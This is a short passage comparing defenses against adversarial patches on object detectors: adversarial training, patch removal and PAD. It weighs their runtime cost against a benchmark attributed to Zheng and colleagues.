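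Adversarial training does not slow the detector down once training is complete. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, patch removal adds at least a few hundredths of a second per image, and PAD adds about half a minute. This benchmark has the largest shared set of patches, but it includes no adversarially trained detector, so it does not directly compare removal with adversarial training.
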